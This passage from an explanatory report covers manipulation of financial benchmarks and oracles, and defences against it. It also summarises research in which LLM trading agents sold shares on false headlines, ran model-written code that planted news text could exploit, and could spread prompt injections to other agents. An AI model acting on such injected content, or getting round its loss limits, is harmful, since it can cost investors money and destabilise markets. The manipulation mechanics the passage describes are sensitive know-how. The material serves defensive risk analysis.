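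SEBI alleges that Jane Street first bought bank shares and futures, which raised the index, while building a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day, SEBI says, the firm sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index down. On 17 January 2024, Jane Street bought futures worth 43.7 billion rupees and took an options position more than seven times as large, according to SiliconIndia's *SEBI Bars Jane Street, Orders Rs 4,843 Crore Deposit Over Options Trading*. It lost money on shares and futures that day but gained a net 6.7 billion rupees (about $80 million).

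Over the whole period, the firm made 443.6 billion rupees on index options and lost 76.9 billion on shares and futures, according to SEBI figures reported by Moneylife. These results are consistent with moving prices at a loss to profit on options, but they don't prove manipulation, because a trader who hedges options with shares can also lose on one and gain on the other. SEBI alleges that only 48.4 billion rupees of the gains were unlawful, about 13% of the firm's net total.

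Jane Street denies manipulation. It told its staff in 2025 that it had been doing index arbitrage, trading on a gap between the prices of options and of the shares behind them. Its lawyer told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the shares rose or fell regardless of its trading, and that they rose when it sold (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also argues that surveillance reports by the National Stock Exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). Much depends on whether the size and timing of the share trades made sense as arbitrage, or only as a way to move the index.

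No court or tribunal has decided that question. SEBI lifted its trading ban after Jane Street put the disputed 48.4 billion rupees in escrow, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. That month, SEBI's lawyer said the regulator was still investigating and had not issued a show-cause notice, a formal request for the firm to answer charges. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) also reports that SEBI complained Jane Street had not replied to the interim order.

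The firm's current appeal is over access to order logs that identify who traded with it. SEBI says those traders' identities are irrelevant because it hasn't alleged that they colluded with the firm, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). In December 2026, the tribunal granted partial relief and directed SEBI to share additional documents, as Business Today's *Jane Street gets partial relief as SAT directs SEBI to share additional* (2026) reported.

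SEBI has since accused smaller firms of similar conduct. In September 2026, it alleged that two related companies had used futures trades to distort the prices of less liquid shares and profit on options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

### Averages, medians and random timing

The administrator of a reference price can choose from several ways to calculate it.

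| Method | How it sets the price | How an attacker could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Last trade | Uses the most recent trade | Make one badly priced trade at the right moment |
| Time-weighted average | Averages prices taken at regular intervals | Distort the price greatly for a moment or slightly for the whole period |
| Volume-weighted average | Averages all trades, counting larger ones more | Trade a large amount at a distorted price, or fake volume by trading with a second account |
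| Median of several venues | Uses the middle price | Distort the price at more than half of the venues |
| Randomised window | Samples prices at a time nobody knows in advance | Hold the price long enough to be likely to cover that time |

A price set over a short window can be almost as easy to move as one set by a single trade. On 3 August 2026, India's exchanges introduced a ten-minute closing auction for eligible shares, whose closing price had previously been the volume-weighted average of trades in the last half hour. Ten days later, when options on the Sensex share index were expiring, the index jumped 362 points, or about 0.5%, in around two seconds during the auction. SEBI alleges that two firms placed aggressive orders to benefit their own derivatives positions, according to Prokerala's *SEBI flags alleged manipulation in first Closing Auction Session order* (2026).

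Averaging makes a brief distortion much less effective. Suppose an oracle averages 30 prices, taken a minute apart, and 29 of them are $100. An attacker who controls only the remaining price would have to raise it to $400, a distortion of 300%, to raise the average by 10%. Lowering the average is harder, because even a price of zero would reduce it by only 3.3%.

An attacker who can hold the price for longer needs a smaller distortion. Raising all 30 prices by 10% moves the average as much as raising one of them by 300%. If the cost of moving a price rises with the square of the distortion, the single 300% distortion costs 90,000 units (300²), but the 30 distortions of 10% cost only 3,000 (30 × 10²). A time-weighted average therefore protects well against flash loans, which last for only one transaction, but less well against someone with enough capital to keep buying for half an hour.

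When a reference price is the median of seven sources, an attacker has to control four of them to set it freely. If four honest sources report $99, $100, $100 and $101 and the other three report $1,000, the median is $101. A mean would not give this protection, just as it doesn't protect against a corrupt bank's model updates.

A mean can be more expensive to manipulate than a median when the attacker has to move prices by trading. If all seven venues start at $100, raising four of them to $110 raises the median to $110, but the cheapest way to raise the mean to $110 is to raise all seven by $10. With the same squared costs, moving the median costs 400 units and moving the mean costs 700. A median is therefore more suitable when the main danger is a hacked or dishonest source, and a mean can be better when every source is a real market that is expensive to move. A trimmed mean is a compromise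 between the two.

Using the price at a random time can protect a lender less well than averaging does. If the administrator picks one of the 30 prices at random, an attacker who quadruples one price has a 1 in 30 chance of quadrupling the reference price. The average shift is 10%, the same as if the administrator had averaged all 30 prices, but a lender might survive a certain 10% error more easily than a small chance of a 300% error. Averaging over a long period with a randomly chosen start is safer. Nobody should be able to predict or influence the choice of start, including the people who run the blockchain or the exchange.

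### When these methods fail

If four of the seven sources copy their price from the same exchange, an attacker who moves the price there controls the median. Sources with the same origin should therefore count as one. Administrators should also decide what happens when sources fail, because if two of the seven stop reporting, an attacker needs only three to control the median of the remaining five.

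Using several independent price sources doesn't help much if they all have little trading. Mango's price came from three exchanges, but Eisenberg could afford to buy on all of them. Volume weighting has the same weakness on a quiet night or holiday, when a modest purchase can make up most of the trading.

Keeping a price artificially high for a long time is usually expensive because other traders profit by selling to the attacker until the price returns to normal. This protection weakens when those traders can't act. For example, an exchange may have stopped withdrawals, or someone who controls several consecutive blocks on a blockchain may leave out the transactions that would correct the price. A longer average then gives less protection than one would expect from the number of observations.

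### Duffie and Dworczak on benchmark design

Duffie and Dworczak worked out how much weight a benchmark should give each trade when some traders would profit from moving it. In their model, the administrator knows only the price and size of each trade, and wants the benchmark to match the asset's true value as closely as possible. Each trader privately knows how much they would gain from a change in the benchmark. To manipulate it, a trader has to trade at a distorted price, and loses money in proportion to both the size of the trade and the distortion.

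The logic is easiest to see with a volume-weighted average. Suppose *V* barrels of oil trade in total, and a manipulator buys *s* of them at *z* dollars above the fair price. The benchmark rises by about *sz*/*V*. If the manipulator's contracts gain *R* dollars for every $1 rise in the benchmark, the profit is

*Rsz*/*V* − *sz*

Manipulation is profitable whenever the manipulator's contract exposure, *R*, is greater than the volume traded, *V*, whatever the size of the trade or the distortion. If 100,000 barrels trade, someone with contracts on 80,000 barrels has no reason to manipulate the price, but someone with contracts on 2 million does. Duffie and Dworczak prove that no other weighting by trade size can deter everyone if the largest exposure, adjusted for how costly manipulation is, exceeds the expected volume.

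Deterring everyone from manipulation, even where possible, may not give the most accurate benchmark, because it can require too little weight on small, honest trades. The best formula gives almost no weight to tiny trades, which are cheap to distort. The weight rises with trade size but levels off for large trades, so that traders with the most to gain can't dominate the benchmark. The table shows a numerical example with ten traders.

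| Formula | Chance that a trader manipulates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best weighting by size | 28% | 0.142 |
| Volume weighting with a cap on each trade's weight | 24% | 0.149 |
| Ordinary volume weighting | 7% | 0.190 |

Volume weighting deters the most manipulation but has the largest error, because the manipulators who remain choose the largest trades, which get the most weight. The capped version is nearly as accurate as the best formula and much easier to calculate.

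A cap works only if traders can't avoid it by splitting their orders. If trades above 1,000 barrels all receive the same weight, someone can split one trade of 5,000 barrels into five of 1,000 and have five times the influence. Duffie and Dworczak show that when the administrator can't detect or prevent this, ordinary volume weighting is the best formula of the kind they consider. An administrator who knows who made each trade should therefore apply the cap to each trader's combined orders. That's difficult in DeFi, where one person can open many accounts.

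These results assume that traders don't collude, that attempts to raise and lower the price are equally likely, and that manipulated prices are less accurate than honest ones. They cover only formulas that weight prices by trade size, so they don't show whether a median would be better. In the published *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) also identify the only linear formula that withstands a certain form of collusion.

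Jarrow and Li (2022) reach the opposite conclusion using a different model, in which one large trader trades both an index's assets and its derivatives and hides among many smaller traders. They find that equal weighting discourages this trader from manipulating, while volume weighting encourages it, partly by giving the trader more influence over the price. An administrator who mainly fears one dominant trader should therefore test both kinds of weighting on past data before choosing.

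### Slow prices in a crash

A slow reference price is harder to manipulate but can be dangerous when the market really falls. Suppose a lender uses a 30-minute average to value a $100 token and lends up to 75% of that value. If the market price suddenly drops to $60 and stays there, the average is still $93.33 after five minutes. Anyone could then buy a token for $60, borrow $70 against it and never repay. This would remain profitable until the average fell to $80, 15 minutes after the crash. The lender would also be slow to sell existing borrowers' collateral, and could lose more if the price kept falling.

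For new loans, the lender can use the average price or the current price, whichever is lower. An attacker who briefly pushes up the current price gains nothing, because the average stays low. After a crash, people can't borrow against the old value, because the lender uses the lower current price.

Using the lower price to decide when to sell existing borrowers' collateral is riskier, because a brief fall could trigger sales that honest borrowers don't deserve. During a market crash in October 2025, the token USDe fell to about 65 cents on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance while staying close to its usual $1 on other markets. Binance used its own prices to value collateral, so some customers lost theirs. It later paid about $283 million to customers affected by the price falls in USDe and two other tokens. A lender can reduce this danger by selling only when several independent markets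 show the same fall, and by selling in stages. Both safeguards delay sales, so the lender should also lend a smaller share of the collateral's value.

### Limits on loans and positions

If the reference price remains cheap to move, the defender can limit how much anyone gains by moving it. Suppose an attacker owns tokens worth $4 million, makes them appear to be worth $20 million, and borrows half that amount. The attacker keeps the $10 million loan and abandons the tokens, for a profit of $6 million before the cost of moving the price. If the lender allows no more than $3 million of borrowing against that token, the attacker would give up $4 million in tokens for at most $3 million in cash.

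The limit has to cover all accounts together, and it should depend on how much money someone would lose by holding the price at a false level. The lender can estimate this loss from the orders available at each price. It should use data from quiet periods, when prices are cheapest to move, and keep the estimate low, because honest traders may cancel their orders and an attacker may recover part of the cost by selling later. Platforms should be especially cautious about lending against unrealised profits, which Mango allowed, because a false price can create them in minutes.

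Exchanges can limit positions in the same way. In October 2025, SEBI began limiting each trader's net position in index options to 50 billion rupees during the day, less than a sixth of the position it says Jane Street took on 17 January 2024.

These limits also affect honest users. A borrower with a thinly traded token may be unable to get a loan they could easily repay, and one large borrower can use up the whole allowance. The lender can reserve part of the allowance for small loans, and raise the limit if trading in the token stays high for several months.

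## Trading halts and loss limits outside the model

A cap on order size can protect a trading firm when its agent is wrong, much as a cap on lending protects a platform when its reference price is wrong. The software that checks the agent's orders only compares the size of each order with the limit, so a false news story that fools the agent can't change the result of the check. The limit caps the damage, but the agent can still make bad trades within it.

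The agent must not be able to bypass the software. It shouldn't have its own login to the broker or permission to change the limits, and the software has to get prices and holdings from the broker instead of from the agent. Even then, a loss limit can't guarantee a maximum loss. If a share closes at $100 and opens the next morning at $80, a rule that stops trading after a 3% loss takes effect when the loss is already 20%.

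### Pre-trade checks and kill switches

A pre-trade check tests each order before it reaches the exchange, for example against a maximum size or a range of reasonable prices. A position cap limits how much of an asset an account can hold. A kill switch cancels unfilled orders and blocks new ones.

The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after old code came back into use on one server on 1 August 2012 and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million within 45 minutes. No attacker was involved. As Wang and Saxena point out, nothing outside the trading logic stopped the orders.

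Knight was the first firm to face enforcement under Rule 15c3-5, which the US market regulator adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests an error. The EU regulation RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to check the price, value and volume of their orders before sending them, and to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders.

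These rules mainly guard against runaway programs and orders that a customer can't pay for. They wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from selling 300 shares in response to a false headline, because the customer owns the shares and the order is an ordinary size. A firm therefore needs tighter limits of its own. Many may not have them. Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals in which 72% of banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

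A limit also has to apply to the right quantity, which is harder with options. Suppose an agent sells a contract that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell them at $95. It collects $100 overall and can lose at most $400. If an attacker talks the agent out of buying the second contract, the possible loss rises to about $9,900, although the agent's view of the share hasn't changed. A cap on the money spent on options wouldn't prevent this. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the largest possible loss on the whole position before each trade and capping that instead.

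### Exchange pauses

Exchanges can stop trading for everyone. Under Limit Up-Limit Down, the US system for individual stocks, a large company's share price normally can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A separate system halts the whole US stock market when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13% and 20%.

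A trading halt gives people time to check whether a story is true. It protects even traders who have no loss limits of their own, but only a price move can trigger it, so it can't prevent the first losses. The trigger also depends on how quickly the price falls, which matters when many AI agents sell over several minutes.

### Ratings of 15 published trading agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena checked whether designers of LLM trading agents had included such controls. They started with 127 papers and kept 15 that described a trading agent in enough detail to rate. Two people separately rated each design on nine measures, using a checklist of features, and agreed on 126 of 135 ratings. The table shows how many designs received each rating for the five measures most relevant to crashes.

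| Control | None | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of a coming crash | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Stopping trades without waiting for the LLM | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Limiting losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recovering after a crash | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Checking news sources | 7 | 8 | 0 |

Partial ratings could be generous. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, received one for fast reaction because its risk managers can overrule its traders. But those managers are also LLMs, and even in its fastest configuration the system took more than four minutes to reach a decision, by which time a sudden crash might be nearly over.

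The other four measures covered prompt injection, misuse of tools, corrupted memory and harm to other traders. Designs got full marks on these only by leaving something out, such as the ability to place orders.

The ratings are based on the papers, so a low rating doesn't prove that a running system lacks the control. They also require expert judgement. When Wang and Saxena had an LLM rate five of the designs, 24 of its 45 ratings differed from those of the human experts.

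### What the released code contains

Seven of the 15 designs have official code releases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined each release three times without running the code, and gave the same rating all three times in 56 of 63 cases. A separate reading of the code settled the disagreements. The model had already seen the ratings based on the papers, which may have influenced its ratings of the code.

None of the seven releases enforced a stop-loss, a position cap or any other loss limit outside the LLM. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss was a number that the model wrote in its report. FinAgent had stop-loss code that the program never used, and FinMem's cautious mode was switched off. None of the releases could send orders to a broker, so these gaps are harmless until someone connects the code to a brokerage account, and that person would need to build the limits first.

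Two releases, ContestTrade and FinRobot, also ran code written by the model directly on the operator's computer. Text planted in a news feed could therefore cause hostile code to run there. That code might be able to change any trading limits that run on the same computer, so the limits should run on a separate system that the agent can't access.

These are research prototypes, and commercial products may be better protected. Wang and Saxena think commercial products probably have similar weaknesses, but they did not test any.

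### Three models, one headline and four hoaxes

To see how agents might act without these limits, Wang and Saxena tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of which is now its maker's newest model. Each model managed 300 shares and had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the stock, the recent price change and whether the position was losing money. Half the tests also included one false, unsourced headline about a regulatory investigation. Each model made 324 decisions.

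DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every test with the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of them. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation, but it often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares.

The wording of the headline made little difference. DeepSeek and Luna also usually sold in response to two other kinds of false company news, including when their instructions imitated a multi-agent design with analysts and a risk manager.

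The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |

Luna was much more cautious about the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation. But it always sold on the Emulex press release, so its caution about one kind of story doesn't guarantee caution about another.

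Gemini seems to have recognised one hoax from its training data. The table shows its response when the Associated Press tweet referred to the president by title. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and usually identified the tweet as the 2013 hack or a hoax. A firm that tests its agent on famous hoaxes may therefore be testing whether the agent remembers them, which won't help against a new one.

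### A simulated market with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena then used these decisions to drive hundreds of agents in a simulated market for one stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, which is how long TradingAgents needed to make one. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. The researchers ran each test 50 times and counted a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

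They tested three shocks. The first was the false headline, which 14 of every 15 agents saw. The second was a trader selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and the third was a faster sale of 220,000 shares, meant to resemble the US flash crash of 2010. The table shows the average deepest fall when 400 agents used DeepSeek's decisions.

| Controls | False headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
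| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Perfect corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze stopped new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. The corroboration requirement made agents ignore the headline unless a second source confirmed it.

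The headline results were almost the same for Luna and Gemini. With DeepSeek's decisions, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the investors lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings.

The headline did more damage than the smaller sale because the agents sold faster, although they sold slightly fewer shares. The other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price was below $100. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 a second, so by a rough calculation the price had to fall about $2.50 to attract enough buyers. The agents sold about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second, which would take a fall of almost $6. The actual fall was larger, partly because each sale moved the price more when the market was volatile.

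The other two shocks involved no false news. DeepSeek's agents made them worse by selling as the price fell, while Luna's agents had no effect because they didn't trade on price changes alone. Corroboration couldn't help here because the price really was falling.

Corroboration can also fail, for example if a second news outlet copies the false story from the first. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. With the freeze and the hard limits also in place, the market did not crash in any run.

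### Why the exchange pause never started

The simulated US exchange pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. A large but steady fall can stay within the limit, which is set 5% below the average price over the last five minutes, because the average falls too. Suppose the price stays at $100 for one minute, then falls steadily to $92 over the next four. The five-minute average is then $96.80 and the limit is $91.96, so a price of $92 does not trigger the pause.

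When the pause was the only control, the headline still caused an 8.2% fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The pause helped more in the larger sale, where it started twice per run on average and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. In the simulation, $12 million of selling over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, which suggests the share was thinly traded. Real US exchanges generally allow 10% moves in smaller companies' shares, so a real pause for such a share might be even less likely to start.

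### Why stop-loss selling made crashes worse

The hard limits stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss but left it holding its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

Each sale lowered the price, which pushed more agents past their own 3% limits, so they sold too. One agent's sale of 300 shares lowered the price by 12 cents in a calm market but could lower it by 60 cents in a very volatile one. If all 400 agents had sold in the same second, the price of a $100 share would have fallen by $48 even at 12 cents per sale.

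Even with the order freeze in place, the larger sale led to a collapse in all 150 runs, because stop-loss sales bypassed the freeze.

A stop-loss can still make sense for a single agent in a busy market, where its sale hardly affects the price. The danger is that many agents will sell at similar points. Investors who bought at different prices would reach their limits at different times, which might weaken the chain of sales, but Wang and Saxena did not test this. A broker whose customers use similar agents should therefore check how many shares their stop-losses could sell at once. A limit that only stops trading avoids the chain of sales but leaves the investor exposed if the price keeps falling.

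### False halts and true bad news

An order freeze can also start when nothing is wrong, because the agents' own trades move the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, this happened 0.6 times per calm hour on average, or 0.2 times with a less sensitive trigger. With Gemini agents, which traded more, it happened 2.4 times, or 1.5 with the less sensitive trigger. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so Gemini agents could be unable to place orders for up to 24 minutes of every hour. The less sensitive trigger still kept crashes within 1.5 percentage points of what they would have been without agents.

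The position cap also had a drawback. Because it equalled the agents' starting position, they could not buy more shares. Doubling the cap to 600 shares let Gemini's agents trade as much as they did without controls, while the hard limits remained about as effective.

A freeze might also trap investors in a share whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by reducing the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price settled close to the new value. But the true value fell only once in this test. If a company were heading for bankruptcy, an investor who could sell early would do better than one whose agent had stopped trading.

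### How much depends on the simulation

The study's main finding held under many changes to the simulation, but the number of agents needed for a crash varied a lot. The table shows how often the headline caused a crash with DeepSeek's decisions.

| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as many traders buying below $100 | 0% | 100% |
| Volatility doesn't make prices easier to move | 0% | 100% |
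| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide every 1 to 10 minutes, each at its own pace | 0% | 13% |
| Agents use a mixture of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Agents follow five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |

Timing mattered most. When agents worked at different speeds, their sales were more spread out and the other traders had time to buy. Even so, 600 such agents crashed the market in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

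When DeepSeek's agents decided every minute instead of every four, they deepened the larger crash to 35.9% because they sold sooner as the price fell. Making an agent's LLM faster can therefore make a crash worse, although its trading limits need to react quickly.

Using different models gave little protection from the headline, since all three usually sold on it. Using different investing styles helped more, because long-term investors often held their shares. But one style followed price trends, and with that style included, Luna's agents turned the smaller sale into a flash crash in every run, which they had never done before.

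Crashing a deeper market took more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood has reported. But those agents would all need to own the same stock and follow the same model's decisions. In the simulation, each agent held about $30,000 of the stock. With average holdings of $3,000, a crash would take roughly ten times as many agents.

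The simulation also relied on only nine answers from each model for each market situation. When Luna instead made fresh decisions during the simulation, the results were similar. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400, which supports the result for the headline. The results for the smaller sale are less certain because some changed greatly when the researchers resampled the models' answers.

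The study is therefore good evidence that similar agents can cause a crash and that simple limits can prevent one. It doesn't show how many agents it would take to crash a particular share. To estimate that, a firm would need a simulation based on the share's real order book and the number of agents that own it.

### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, has worried about similar behaviour for several years. In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, discussed the risks. He feared that AI trading agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*.

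The committee raised the same concern in April 2025 in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). It said that advanced AI strategies could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify shocks, but that autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. That October, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but named herding as a possible future risk, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

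In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that as of June 2026 trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said the Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulations to learn which features of AI agents cause herding. The work could also explore whether markets need something like a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash.

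Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech the Bank of England published on 11 November 2026. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (other traders' willingness to buy and sell).

Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee also examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information.

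These statements are warnings about what could happen, not measurements. Wang and Saxena provide evidence for one part of the concern, that agents may react alike. Of the 15 designs they rated, 14 took news as input and 12 used models from the GPT-4 family, although some of the released code now supports newer models. They also cite a study of more than 350 LLMs. On one leaderboard in that study, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A firm therefore can't assume that its agents will make different mistakes just because they use different models.

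Agents that message each other could also spread a prompt injection. If each infected agent's message reaches ten others, and each has a 10.7% chance of obeying it and passing it on, one infection causes 1.07 more on average. Wang and Saxena estimate that with 20 readers per message, the chance of a lasting outbreak is 85%. They took the 10.7% from tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and those tests measured only whether an attack succeeded, not whether the model passed it on. The true risk may therefore be lower, but limiting how many agents a message can reach would reduce it for any model.

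### When halts do harm

A halt stops buyers as well as sellers. US regulators found that many automated traders who normally supplied liquidity paused during the 2010 flash crash, which left fewer buyers as prices fell. But a halt also helped that day, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in its main share-index futures for five seconds and prices then stabilised and began to recover. One important difference is that the exchange stopped everyone in that market at once, while the automated traders withdrew separately and others could keep selling.

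Traders may also rush to sell before a halt they expect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its share markets after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Many observers blamed the rule for encouraging investors to sell while they still could. The two thresholds were so close together that prices had little time to settle between them.

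Halts can also make related assets harder to price. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders couldn't easily value a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading.

Wang and Saxena's simulation can't show whether their freeze would cause such problems, because the traders who buy below $100 never withdraw. Real buyers might stop buying if they expected the agents to resume selling ten minutes later. Bringing agents back gradually, with small orders at first, could reduce this risk, though the study did not test it. Freezing the orders of firms that supply liquidity requires particular care, because it removes prices that other traders rely on.

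An attacker could also set off a freeze on purpose, for example to keep rival agents from trading. With the simulation's settings, the most sensitive trigger corresponds to a fall of roughly 15 to 25 cents on a $100 share, which selling about 400 to 600 shares at once could cause. This would cost much less than crashing the market and would usually do less harm, because the agents would lose ten minutes of trading instead of selling their investors' shares at a bad price. But an attacker who could repeat it all day might effectively shut the agents down.

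A less sensitive trigger makes it harder for an attacker to set off a freeze. A firm can also have a person review repeated freezes and let that person sell or reduce a position while the agent remains blocked. The reviewer should independently check the story and the price before doing so, because an attacker who can set off the freeze may also try to fool the reviewer.

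## Deciding which defences to deploy first

An assessment usually finds more weaknesses than a firm can fix at once. To decide where to start, the firm can estimate how much money each defence would save in a year:

yearly net benefit = successful attacks per year × loss per success × share prevented − running cost − cost of false alarms

Multiplying the first two terms gives the expected yearly loss without the defence. The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times the attack success rate, which the firm can estimate from its own tests. For example, if ten false stories a year reach a trading agent and each has a 40% chance of causing a bad trade, the firm should expect four successful attacks.

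A defence can reduce losses by stopping attacks or by limiting the damage from each one. In the formula, a check that stops 75% of attacks has the same value as a cap that cuts every loss by 75%. The cost of false alarms includes investigators' time, missed trades and the customers who leave after the firm wrongly blocks their payments.

### An invented example

Suppose a small broker has four weaknesses. Its trading agent acts on unverified news, thieves can disguise payments to evade its fraud model, its trading programs rely on a single price feed, and nobody checks the data used to retrain the fraud model. All the figures in the table are invented.

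| Weakness | Defence | Successful attacks a year | Loss per success | Share prevented | Running cost | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | Retrain on disguised frauds | 2,000 | $400 | 50% | $80,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| Price feed | Compare with a second feed | 0.1 | $3,000,000 | 90% | $120,000 | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| News agent | Cap trades on unverified news | 4 | $50,000 | 75% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
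| Retraining data | Audit approved payments | 0.2 | $600,000 | 60% | $60,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |

In the first row, 2,000 frauds of $400 each cost the broker $800,000 a year. Retraining prevents half of that, or $400,000, and costs $180,000 including false alarms, which leaves a net saving of $220,000.

If the broker can afford all four defences, it should deploy them in this order. If it has only $100,000 a year for running costs, it should compare the defences by net benefit per dollar spent. This is $4.50 for the cap on news trades, $2.75 for retraining the fraud model and about $1.17 for the second feed. The cap and the retraining together cost exactly $100,000 and have a net benefit of $310,000. The comparison should also include one-off costs, spread over the years each defence will last.

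### How the order changes

The next table shows each defence's net benefit when one assumption changes. The fraud model's figure stays the same in the last two columns because the broker can count frauds from customers' complaints but must guess how often the other attacks happen.

| Defence | Original estimate | False alarms cost three times as much | Attacks ten times rarer | Attacks ten times more common |
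|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the fraud model | $220,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Second price feed | $140,000 | $120,000 | −$103,000 | $2,570,000 |
| Cap on news trades | $90,000 | $10,000 | −$45,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Audit approved payments | $7,000 | −$3,000 | −$58,000 | $655,000 |

In the original estimate, the retrained fraud model wrongly blocks 5,000 more payments a year, at a cost of $20 each. If they actually cost $60 each, perhaps because some customers close their accounts, the second price feed becomes the best choice and the audits no longer save more than they cost.

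Errors in the estimated attack frequencies affect the ranking even more, and these are the figures the broker knows least about. If the other three kinds of attack are ten times rarer than the broker thought, only the fraud model is worth fixing, but if they are ten times more common, the fraud model should come last.

### Working with unknown frequencies

The broker can often make a decision without knowing the exact frequency. It can instead calculate the frequency at which a defence would just pay for itself:

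break-even frequency = (running cost + cost of false alarms) / (loss per success × share prevented)

The second price feed breaks even at $130,000 / $2,700,000, or about 0.048 successful attacks a year, so the broker only has to judge whether a successful attack is likely more than once every 21 years. The cap on news trades breaks even at 1.6 successful attacks a year, and the audits at one every five and a half years.

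Years without a successful attack are only weak evidence that attacks are rare. If nobody has successfully attacked the price feed in ten years, the broker can rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 0.3 a year (three divided by ten, the same shortcut that works for failed test attacks). That limit is six times the break-even frequency, and it assumes that the broker would have noticed an attack and that attacks haven't become easier since.

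Using the middle value of a range can undervalue a defence. Suppose the broker thinks the frequency is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 attack a year. The average is 0.37, and at that frequency the second feed has a net benefit of $869,000, compared with $140,000 at the middle value. Nearly all the difference comes from the highest frequency, so the broker should check whether it is realistic. Ten years without an attack would make a frequency of one a year very unlikely.

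The broker can estimate a low, middle and high value for each uncertain figure, then start with the defences that pay for themselves across the whole range. If a defence is worthwhile only at the high end, the broker could try a cheaper version first, or spend a few months counting attempted attacks.

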